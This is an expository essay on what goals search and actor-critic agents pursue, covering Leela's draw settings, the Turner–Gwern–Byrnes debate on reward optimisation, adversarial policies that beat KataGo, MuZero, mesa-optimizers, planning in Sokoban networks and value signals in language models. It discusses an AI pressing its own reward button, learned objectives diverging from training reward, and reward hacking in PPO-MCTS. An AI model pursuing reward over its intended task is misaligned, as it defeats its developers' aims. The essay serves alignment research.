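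DrawScore and contempt both change the action criterion. DrawScore changes how much an outcome is worth, as KataGo's score weights do, while contempt changes the estimated probabilities of the outcomes, so it is more like a new belief about the opponent than a new goal.

### Is this goal pursuit?

DrawScore resembles Adams and Dickinson's test, in which rats pressed a lever less once its sugar pellets had become unpleasant. DrawScore makes draws worth less to White, and the search applies the new value to every position it evaluates. With enough simulations, Leela should avoid drawish lines from many different positions, using whatever moves are available, without anyone editing its evaluation of each move. A large search therefore meets the definition of goal pursuit, because its choices change when an outcome's value changes.

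These settings don't change the policy head, so a small search may still follow the lines that the policy head usually rates highest. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) therefore recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions) when using contempt. The earlier formula for when values outweigh priors gives a similar number. If c = 1, a move with a prior of 0.01 and a value advantage of 0.02 needs about 9,600 simulations to overtake a move with a prior of 0.99.

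When Leela searches only one node, it plays the policy head's top move, and neither setting has any effect. So the same engine can behave like the lightly trained rats when it searches long enough and like the overtrained rats when it moves immediately.

Even in a large search, DrawScore changes how the search scores the value head's predictions at the leaves, but not the play those predictions are based on. The predictions depend on how the players in the training games behaved, and in ordinary training a draw is worth half a point to both sides. A predicted 35% chance of a draw therefore assumes that White will keep playing as usual, whereas a player who has to win would take more risks later. Training on games with the new scoring could correct this, and Leela's developers did one test run with only Armageddon games.

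The evidence for these changes in style is mixed, and it comes mostly from developers' notes and examples rather than controlled experiments. Leela Chess Zero's developers report that DrawScore, which dates from 2020, had little effect on the engine's choice of openings. The engine may still have taken the new value of a draw into account. If all the reasonable openings lead to draws about equally often, DrawScore lowers their values by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

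## Is a search agent after the reward, a win or its own estimate?

When Leela searches for a winning line in an ordinary game, at least three descriptions fit what it does. It could be pursuing the reward that training attached to winning, the win itself, or positions that its value head rates highly. These usually coincide, because a win brings the reward and a good value head rates winning positions highly. Alex Turner, the essayist Gwern and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have disagreed, partly in replies to one another, about which description suits agents like AlphaZero. Their disagreement is partly about words and partly about facts, and experiments on Go programs and on MuZero bear on the factual part.

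### Three answers

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives the example of an AI that puts trash in a bin while a human presses a button to reward it. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. None of those computations concerned the button, so the updates don't make the AI want the button pressed. The AI may later work out that it could press the button itself. But it would also predict that doing so would only train it to press the button more often, and nothing in its training has made it want that.

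Training does select agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness, but it did not produce animals that aim for it.

The essay also defines a *reward optimizer* by its behaviour, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Such an agent does not have to represent reward internally or search for it. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, but later argued that its lesson also covers AlphaZero. AlphaZero learns an evaluator from the reward and then searches with the evaluator, so it may pursue something that accompanied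 reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Turner accepts that an agent optimises reward if most of its power comes from searching on the reward directly, but denies that AlphaZero works like this.

Gwern thinks AlphaZero optimises reward. If its search goes on long enough, it reaches the end of every possible game, where the rules determine the true result, and the network's errors no longer matter. Gwern therefore calls the network a cache, a store of approximate answers that the search would otherwise have to work out again. Adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes. Training also supports this view, since the value estimates are learned from real results. As evidence, Gwern cites Go and chess programs that sacrificed territory or pieces when they were ahead, to make the win safer, and took big risks when they were behind.

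Byrnes argues that AlphaZero plans towards a high learned value. Except near the end of a game, its simulations stop in unfinished positions, and it uses the learned value function to evaluate them. Byrnes expects more advanced AI to plan this way too, because many of its plans would be too vague to evaluate by any other means. For example, a learned value function could rate an AI's half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope, but it is hard to see how anyone could write a reward function that does.

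With enough experience, the learned values might come to match the true rewards. Byrnes doubts they will in a world that keeps changing, has too many actions to try, and includes irreversible ones. For example, an agent that wrongly assigns a low value to going through a one-way door will avoid it and never get the experience that would correct the value.

Turner's essay makes a similar point about the theorems which guarantee that some algorithms find the best policy. One such algorithm, value iteration, passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it until the values stop changing. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would reach the agent's current state, and the agent would travel to get it. Turner thinks real agents don't do this because they don't explore everything, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon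 kill itself.

### How much of this is about words?

Gwern's evidence shows that a program that gives up territory for a safer win is not maximising territory. It doesn't show whether the program is after reward, wins or high value estimates. These programs were rewarded for winning by any margin, and their value networks learned to predict wins, so the sacrifice is consistent with all three goals. Of the correlates Turner mentions, the evidence counts against capturing pieces but not against winning.

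To tell the three goals apart, someone would have to change the reward for a win. Suppose that after training, an operator changes Black's reward to 0 for an ordinary win and 1 for a certain kind of loss. Black can now choose a move that wins in the ordinary way, a move that leads to the newly rewarded loss, or a move that leads to an ordinary loss that the value network mistakes for a near-certain win.

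| What the search relies on | Ordinary win | Rewarded loss | Overrated loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimates only | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.95 | overrated loss |
| True results, old scoring | 1 | −1 | −1 | ordinary win |
| True results, new scoring | 0 | 1 | −1 | rewarded loss |

A short search chooses the overrated loss, as Byrnes's description predicts. A search that reaches the end of the game chooses according to the scoring in its own rules. If the operator changed only the signal sent to the trainer, the search never uses that signal, so even an unlimited search would still favor ordinary wins. If the operator also changed the rules inside the search, the search chooses the rewarded loss over the ordinary win, as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires.

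The three writers would have little reason to dispute this table. Turner grants that a search on true reward optimises reward, Byrnes makes an exception for positions close to the end, and Gwern knows that the network can misjudge a leaf. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, namely whether to describe an agent's goal by what it would do with unlimited search or by what it does with the search it has. Gwern can say that a person who takes a wrong turn on the way home still wants to get home, which is reasonable as long as the person turns round when the street looks unfamiliar. The choice of words ought to depend on how readily search and training correct a bad estimate, which is a factual question.

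### How far the convergence argument reaches

For AlphaZero playing a game of finite length, Gwern is right about what happens as search continues without limit. An untried move's exploration bonus keeps growing, so every move with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit. The same holds at each later position, until the tree contains the whole game. The network evaluates each unfinished position only once, so the number of its estimates is finite, while the number of simulations that end in a true result keeps growing. The estimates therefore make up a shrinking share of every average. Since visits also concentrate on the best moves, the averages approach the results of perfect play.

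Practical searches are far from that limit. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so there are more than 15 million ways to play the next three moves, and a search of ten million visits cannot try them all. But the search only has to find the moves that expose an error, and how hard that is depends on the priors as well as the values.

Suppose a position is lost but the network's value estimates give no sign of it, so the search visits the opponent's moves roughly in proportion to their priors. If a single opposing move with a prior of 1% exposes the error, about one simulation in 100 will try it. If exposing the error takes three such moves, with obvious replies in between, about one simulation in a million will play them all. With four, it is one in 100 million, and a search of ten million visits would usually miss the danger. Whether a program corrects a mistake almost at once or not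 at all can therefore depend on how many unlikely moves it takes to expose it.

### Go programs that lost from "winning" positions

Go should suit Gwern's argument, because Byrnes's worries about a changing world and irreversible actions hardly apply. The rules never change, the search follows them exactly, and a program can play as many games as its makers can run without lasting harm to itself.

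Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The programs learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their search predicted KataGo's replies by querying its network, but they had no access to the network's weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, and a rule against early passing stopped it completely. The second version learned to get KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it then captured. Training the second version took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

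This adversary loses to human amateurs, so KataGo did not lose to it simply because it was a stronger Go player. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

For most of a game it was losing, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before its group was captured. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the group is beyond saving. KataGo's search, as usual, favored moves leading to highly rated positions, but the ratings were badly wrong.

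More search helped, though slowly. Without search, KataGo lost all of 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than any human, it lost 97%. With a million visits it lost 82%, and with ten million, 72%. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between 58% and 84%. The trend fits Gwern's argument, but raising KataGo's share of wins from 3% to 28% took about 2,400 times as much search, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

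#### Why training left the error in place

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays against itself, while fights between large groups of other shapes are common. What the network learns from the common fights does not carry over well enough to the ring-shaped groups. Self-play also doesn't supply an opponent that would punish the mistake, since both players use the same network. The training signal was correct, but KataGo did not get enough of it in positions with ring-shaped groups.

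The developer contrasts this with a second weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The trick depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position. That rule almost never matters in play, and switching to a different version of it does not change the network's predictions in these positions. Both heads therefore miss the danger, but only for two or three moves, so search corrects this error much more easily than the misjudged rings. The search applies the rule even though the network's predictions do not reflect it. Gwern's picture of a search that corrects its cache is accurate here.

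#### What defences achieved

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of self-play games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after it was trained further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary to find a weakness and then training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

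| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program faced a different adversary, so the rows do not rank the defences. But none of the defences held, and these four adversaries all relied on some form of ring. The rings differed in ways that looked slight to humans but were enough to defeat what the networks had learned. The transformer result also counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead.

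The defences helped somewhat. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so eight times as much search nearly eliminated the weakness. Extra search did not protect the undefended KataGo from the original adversary in this way. Better estimates and more search seem to work together here, perhaps because training leaves errors that fewer moves can expose. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so covering the whole range of rings this way would take a lot of it.

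*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network judged ring-shaped groups more accurately than a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks, and cut what the paper calls the attack probability from 70% to 24%. Ju, Wu and colleagues measured this on 24 existing games by Wang and colleagues' adversary. Given how the other defences fared, the result is little evidence of how the new network would perform against an adversary trained against it.

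#### What the losses say about the goal

Gwern does not treat these attacks as evidence against planning agents, because agents without search tend to be even easier to exploit. KataGo fits this pattern, as it did worst with no search. A loss can come from a mistake in pursuing a win, so it does not show that KataGo was pursuing something else. KataGo estimates its chance of winning, and its search uses the actual result when it reaches the end of a game.

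But the attacks do weaken the case for leaving the value estimates out of the description. Someone who assumed that KataGo chooses whatever wins would have predicted that it would save its group, which human players can easily do, while someone who looked at its value estimates would have predicted that it would let the group die. The second prediction would have been right in most games against the undefended program, at every amount of search that anyone has tested. Byrnes's description is therefore more useful for predicting what such a program will do next, and Gwern's for predicting the direction in which its play will change if it gets more time. Turner's claim that AlphaZero may pursue some correlate of winning is harder to test on this evidence, since nobody has identified a correlate that explains the mistakes better than a badly estimated chance of winning does.

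### When the agent has learned its own model

The convergence argument assumes that the search uses the true rules. MuZero's search uses learned networks instead, so more simulations bring it closer to the best plan according to those networks. Whether that plan is also the best in reality depends on how accurate the networks' predictions are.

MuZero is in one respect a better candidate for a reward optimizer than AlphaZero, because it predicts rewards inside its search tree. Suppose Turner's trash-collecting AI were a MuZero-style agent that had pressed the reward button a few times by accident. Its networks might then predict a large reward for pressing the button, and a search that came across this option would choose it long before pressing had become a habit. An agent that had never pressed the button would have to generalise from other experience, and might not predict an unusually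 large reward. Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach early in training makes particular sense for a MuZero-style agent.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far such predictions can be trusted. They trained 80 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards from the real environment. The predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, even when the agent followed its usual policy. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policy that the same agent would learn later. He and colleagues point out that searching deeper doesn't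 help find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is good.

They tested this by removing the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that any success would come from the model itself. In the pole task, this search worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search using the real environment. In the other two tasks it failed completely. Restoring the policy network's priors helped, both by saving time and by keeping the search on familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that priors help the value network in the same way. A MuZero agent that searched more freely would therefore depend more on its least reliable predictions.

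The contrast with AlphaZero is clearest at the end of a game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero that turns its hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. In a search tree from Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the hidden states beyond the end of the game decoded into blurred boards, a sign that these states were unfamiliar to the model. The value predictions still stayed consistent well past the end of the game, as MuZero's training is meant to ensure. If they are wrong, MuZero's search has only more estimates from the same network to draw on, whereas AlphaZero's search would correct them with the true result of the game.

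However, Guei and colleagues found that the errors shrank or stayed within bounds when averaged over several steps, which helps to explain why MuZero plays well with an imperfect model. They also varied the number of simulations around a baseline of 400 per move. In Go and Gomoku, where the learned model was more accurate, playing strength scaled well with more simulations. In the Atari games, where the model was less accurate, adding simulations beyond a certain point could make the agent play worse.

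## Can a policy without a critic evaluate outcomes for itself?

In CoinRun, the actor ran through the wall where its critic's prediction peaked, so it was not using that critic to choose its actions. It could still have been evaluating outcomes itself. Training could shape the many layers between a policy network's input and its action probabilities to work out where several actions lead, rate the results and favour the best. Deleting the critic would not remove this computation. Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it does this.

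### Learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Training is an optimizer because it searches through network parameters for those that bring high reward. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

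An agent that has to solve a million different mazes could store a good first step for each, or use a short procedure that traces routes and compares them. The procedure needs fewer parameters and works in mazes the agent has never seen. For reasons like these, Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely when tasks are varied and training favours compact solutions.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss architectures with built-in search, such as AlphaZero. A network that already has a search procedure gains less from learning another, so hand-written search may make mesa-optimizers less likely. They doubt that it entirely removes the incentive to learn one, because programmers are unlikely to write the best search procedure for every situation. An agent with hand-written search also still learns what to search for, through its value network.

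### What action probabilities reveal about value

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some information about value in a good policy. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use it to motivate their experiments. Suppose a policy is optimal for a return that includes a bonus for varied choices, as in soft actor-critic. Its probabilities are then

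π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ sets the weight of the bonus. Let V(s) be τ times the logarithm of that sum. This is the *soft value* of the situation, which counts the bonus as well as the reward. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

so the logarithm of an action's probability is its advantage divided by τ. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes V:

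Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ · (log π(a|s) − log π(b|s))

Anyone who knows τ can therefore calculate from the probabilities how much better one action is than another, but not V, because adding the same amount to every Q in a situation raises V by that amount without changing the probabilities. The table shows this for a mouse at a junction in two mazes, with τ = 0.1.

| Maze | Q(right) | Q(left) | V | Probability of turning right |
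|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese nearby | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 88% |
| Cheese far away | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 88% |

The mouse behaves identically at both junctions, although the second is worth only about a third as much. Its network has to get the difference of 0.2 right, but it doesn't need to represent 0.91 or 0.31 anywhere.

Knowing the rewards would close this gap in simple cases. If each action has a certain result and there is no discounting, then Q(s, a) is the next reward plus the soft value of the next situation. Adding up the identity over a whole episode cancels the values in between and leaves

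V(start) = total reward − τ · Σ log π

But the total reward has to come from outside the policy.

Xu and colleagues offer the identity as an intuition, not a proof, and real networks are only approximately soft-optimal. The identity also describes only a policy's outputs, not how the network computes them, so a table of memorised probabilities would satisfy it just as well as a network that predicts and rates each outcome. The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents have the same limitation.

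### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence about what a policy network computes comes from Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network for such tasks. Its memory carries over from one step to the next and is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The version that later studies examined most closely runs its three layers three times before each action. DRC is trained by an actor-critic method, with the policy and value outputs on the same network, and has no built-in model or search. Even so, DRC agents solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving, which suggests that they use the extra computation to plan.

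Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the agent's memory. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The probes predicted far better from the agent's memory than from the board itself. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait.

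To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then edited the agent's memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction leading into it. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, depending on which layer they edited, and in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Patterns from random probes succeeded in 4% to 34% of levels on average.

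This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. But the edits inserted the new plan directly, so they don't show how the agent decides that one plan is better than another. For evidence of that, Bush and colleagues rely on examples in which the agent seems to discover that a route is blocked and then changes its plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a DRC agent they had trained themselves. Their probe for box movements was more than 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When they edited the memory at a box's square on hard levels, the box went in the chosen direction 49% of the time. The agent often didn't follow edits that would have trapped a box. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without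 an obvious trap.

They also looked for search, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They probed for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The benefit of extra thinking time also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. A failed probe is weak evidence, though, because the network may store value in a form that the probe cannot read.

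### How the plans compete

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, traces much of the planning process through the weights of the 2024 network. The researchers found that they could read the plan directly from the network's memory, without a probe. Some of the memory's channels, each a grid with one number per square, stand for a direction of movement. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what 59 of these *path channels* had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

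The network starts a plan by raising the numbers next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend the plan from there square by square, more readily in a straight line than around a corner. Walls contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a route and weaken it. Where two routes for the same box diverge, each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path numbers to a Q function, since they carry information about whether a route ends well or badly back to the fork where the agent has to choose. One of their edits tests part of this comparison by making a negative number positive in cases where it had just weakened a neighbouring part of a plan. The neighbouring part then kept its strength in about 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in those for imminent moves. In one level, the agent then planned a route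 through a wall. This edit comes closer to changing an evaluation than the earlier ones did, because it changed how the network treated the end of a route and the effect travelled back towards the choice.

But the path numbers are not estimates of return. Every step in Sokoban reduces the return by 0.1, yet a longer route does not get lower numbers. Short routes normally win because the network extends all routes at about the same speed, so the short ones connect first. The researchers demonstrated this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When they started the memory with both routes drawn except for the last two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter.

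They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer whose learned value function differs harmlessly from the training reward. This is partly right by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The network represents targets as desirable and obstacles as undesirable, and it selects routes accordingly. But its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process and is not represented as part of an objective.

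Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic's value output probably predicts value by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic depends on the plan, which can form without the critic's output. They found the same structures in four more networks that they trained separately, but all had the same architecture, whose board-shaped memory suits this kind of planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more common type of network.

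### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines Leela's policy network without its external search. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary, the experiments replace the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position and measure the effect on the correct move. The effect is much larger at squares where later moves of the winning line will land than at most other squares. One part of the network also carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first, as looking ahead requires.

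Leela's policy network learned to look ahead even though Leela already has a tree search, which is relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' point about hand-written search. Training may even have encouraged this, because the policy head has to predict which moves the search will visit most, and anticipating the next few moves can make those predictions more accurate.

However, the network can look ahead to a good outcome and still not choose it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on their 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favours the right move but the final output doesn't. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves. In 62% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection that carries this information back had a larger effect than cutting the 4,095 other connections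 in the same part of the network.

The final layers override the solution, apparently because they favour safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. If the policy network chose moves by comparing the outcomes it had predicted, it should rarely choose a quiet move over a forced mate.

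Their newer analysis also suggests that Leela's two heads conflict less than they appeared to. In the puzzle position, the value head gives the player an average 21.6% chance of winning, which rises to 75.6% once the right move is on the board. The lower figure is a sensible prediction for a policy that will probably miss the move, just as the junction was worth less to the coin-tossing mouse. Averaging the value head's predictions over the moves the policy head is likely to play gives almost the same figure, 23.0%. So the two heads' outputs are largely consistent for any one position, and Leela has to search, or at least try the move, to benefit from the value head's better evaluation of the next one.

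### Value neurons in language models

The networks in Sokoban and chess had value outputs during training. Language models often learn without a critic, and Xu and colleagues looked for value signals inside several of them. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict from the activity in one layer whether the model would go on to answer a question correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least, and its predictions were nearly as accurate even when less than 1% of the inputs remained. They call these remaining inputs "value neurons". They also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. They used these dopamine neurons to guide an external search.

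The value neurons' predictions are only moderately good before the model starts answering. A standard score is the probability that a question the model will get right receives a higher prediction than one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one model it scored higher than the neurons on both sets. The neurons may therefore be partly tracking how hard a question looks.

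To test whether the model relies on these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The table shows its accuracy after this edit and two comparison edits. One of the comparisons used Wanda, which ranks the importance of a network's parts from its weights and activity.

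| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | Neurons chosen by Wanda set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The researchers also tested factual recall, but only for layer 2, where the damage to mathematics was smallest. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The same edit cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, so the neurons in layer 2 seem to matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. These results don't show whether the same is true in layer 5, where the model could barely solve anything.

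Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons. The chosen neurons may also overlap with the few positions in a network that carry unusually large activity, and setting those to zero could do general damage. The result for Wanda in layer 3 makes this overlap worth checking, because Wanda's selection takes account of activity but not value.

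Even if further work removes both doubts, the lost accuracy would show that the model needs these neurons to reason, but not that it compares options by their value. The model might use them to decide how carefully to work, or they might also carry information about the problem. The probe predicts V, the chance of success from the current situation, and the identity above shows that a policy can choose well without V. To choose between two next steps by value, the model would need a rating for each, or at least the difference between the two ratings.

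### Raising the value of one option

A more direct experiment would find the signals that represent the value of two options, increase one signal, and see whether the network chooses the corresponding option more often. The experimenter would also have to rule out that the edit sets the answer directly, for example by checking that the network still chooses that option more often when it appears under a different label.

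*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with three language models. In one task, the model walked across a 5×5 grid to a goal and could see only the neighbouring cells. In the other, it shopped on a simulated website and was rewarded for how well its purchase matched the instructions. The models often went back and forth without making progress. The smallest model did so in 81% of its attempts on the grid.

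The researchers trained linear probes to rank the available actions. On the grid, they measured an action's value by the distance left to the goal after taking it, using the map the model had seen so far. In the shop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product and averaged the results. The probes often identified a better action than the one the model chose. On the grid, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of situations, and only the model's choice was right in 8% to 13%. On the grid, the probes also ranked moves correctly when a wall forced a detour, so they were not just reading the direction of the goal.

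Next came the edit. Changing a model's activity along the direction that the probe used to read value had limited and inconsistent effects on its choices. A second method worked more consistently, especially in later layers. For this, Luo and colleagues compared pairs of cases that differed in value and recorded how the model's activity differed between them. If Δv is the difference in value and Δh the difference in activity, they fitted a matrix B so that

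Δh ≈ B · Δv

and used B to turn a desired change in value into a change in activity. When they combined the two methods, using the probe to tell which action was better and B to push the model towards it, one model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

The weak effect of the first edit doesn't prove that the network doesn't use value, since the probe may have found a direction that predicts value but isn't the one the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues ran into this problem in Sokoban, where probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the path channels directly worked better.

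The success of the second edit could also have more than one explanation. On the grid, the pairs of cases differed in whether a particular cell was blocked, so the fitted change may carry some of the information "this way is blocked" along with "this way is worth less". In the shop, products with a higher value usually fit the instructions better, so an edit that makes a product look like a better match could change the choice without changing any general signal of value.

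Two other studies from 2026 found modest effects. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* changed models' activity along a direction associated with the incentives in two-player games. It first removed the part of this direction aligned with the answer letters, so the edit could not simply favour a letter. Overall, the effect on choices was weak and selective. It was clearest in two Qwen models when one action was better whatever the opponent did. In one group of nine such games, the edit shifted both models towards the better action every time.

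*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) edited a language model along a direction running from pain to pleasure while the model chose between options. Small edits hardly changed the gap between two answers' scores, and much larger ones changed it modestly. Editing along a direction tied directly to the answer scores had a large effect, which confirms that the method could detect strong control. That effect also illustrates how easily an experimenter can change a choice without changing an evaluation.

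Even an edit that works reliably may not work through the signal it was meant to change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in a model that had to track a changing state, after identifying where the model stored that state. A common steering method produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, but only 6% to 13% of the change it made, measured by squared size, was in the part of the model's activity that stored the state. Later layers might still have converted the rest into the usual form. Similarly, the shopping agent's better purchases show that the edit controls its choices, but not whether it does so by changing how the model rates each product.

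## What changes when the critic is kept for use at deployment?

In 2023, most developers who trained a language model with PPO deployed only the policy. Many never saved or released the value model, although it had learned to evaluate unfinished text. In *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept the value model and used it to guide a tree search as the policy generated text. This makes an actor-critic system similar to AlphaZero without further training, so any change in behaviour comes from how the program uses the existing weights.

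### Searching with the critic from PPO training

The method, PPO-MCTS, runs a tree search before generating each token. A position in the tree is the text so far, and a move is the next token. The selection rule is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, with priors from the PPO policy and leaf evaluations from the value model. The search considers only the policy's most probable tokens, at most 50 in these experiments. The program then samples the next token according to the visit counts.

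During training, the value model learned to predict the return of a partial text if the PPO policy finishes it. That return includes the reward for the finished text, such as a classifier's score for positive sentiment, and a penalty at every token:

−β · log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

Here π is the PPO policy and π₀ is the model before PPO training. With β = 0.15, a token that training has made twice as probable receives a penalty of about 0.10. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the original model, and PPO-MCTS normally includes it in the backup too. Sometimes the program lacks the information to compute it. Liu and colleagues warn that leaving it out raises the risk of reward hacking, where text scores well without being what the developers wanted.

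In the main test, a GPT-2 model had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone, using up to 20 tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower figures suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Value model picks one of 50 finished texts | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Value model picks each token, without a search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
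| Search guided by the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO policy alone, nine times more training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| Search guided by the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The search raised the success rate by 34 points. Longer training brought the policy to almost the same rate without search, but made its text somewhat less fluent. Counting positive continuations alone would not reveal which of the two systems was using a value function.

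Other evaluators would also have produced much of the gain. A search guided by the reward model achieved about five sixths of the improvement, even though that model was trained to score whole texts rather than beginnings. The value model did not help in choosing among finished texts, probably because PPO trains it only on unfinished ones.

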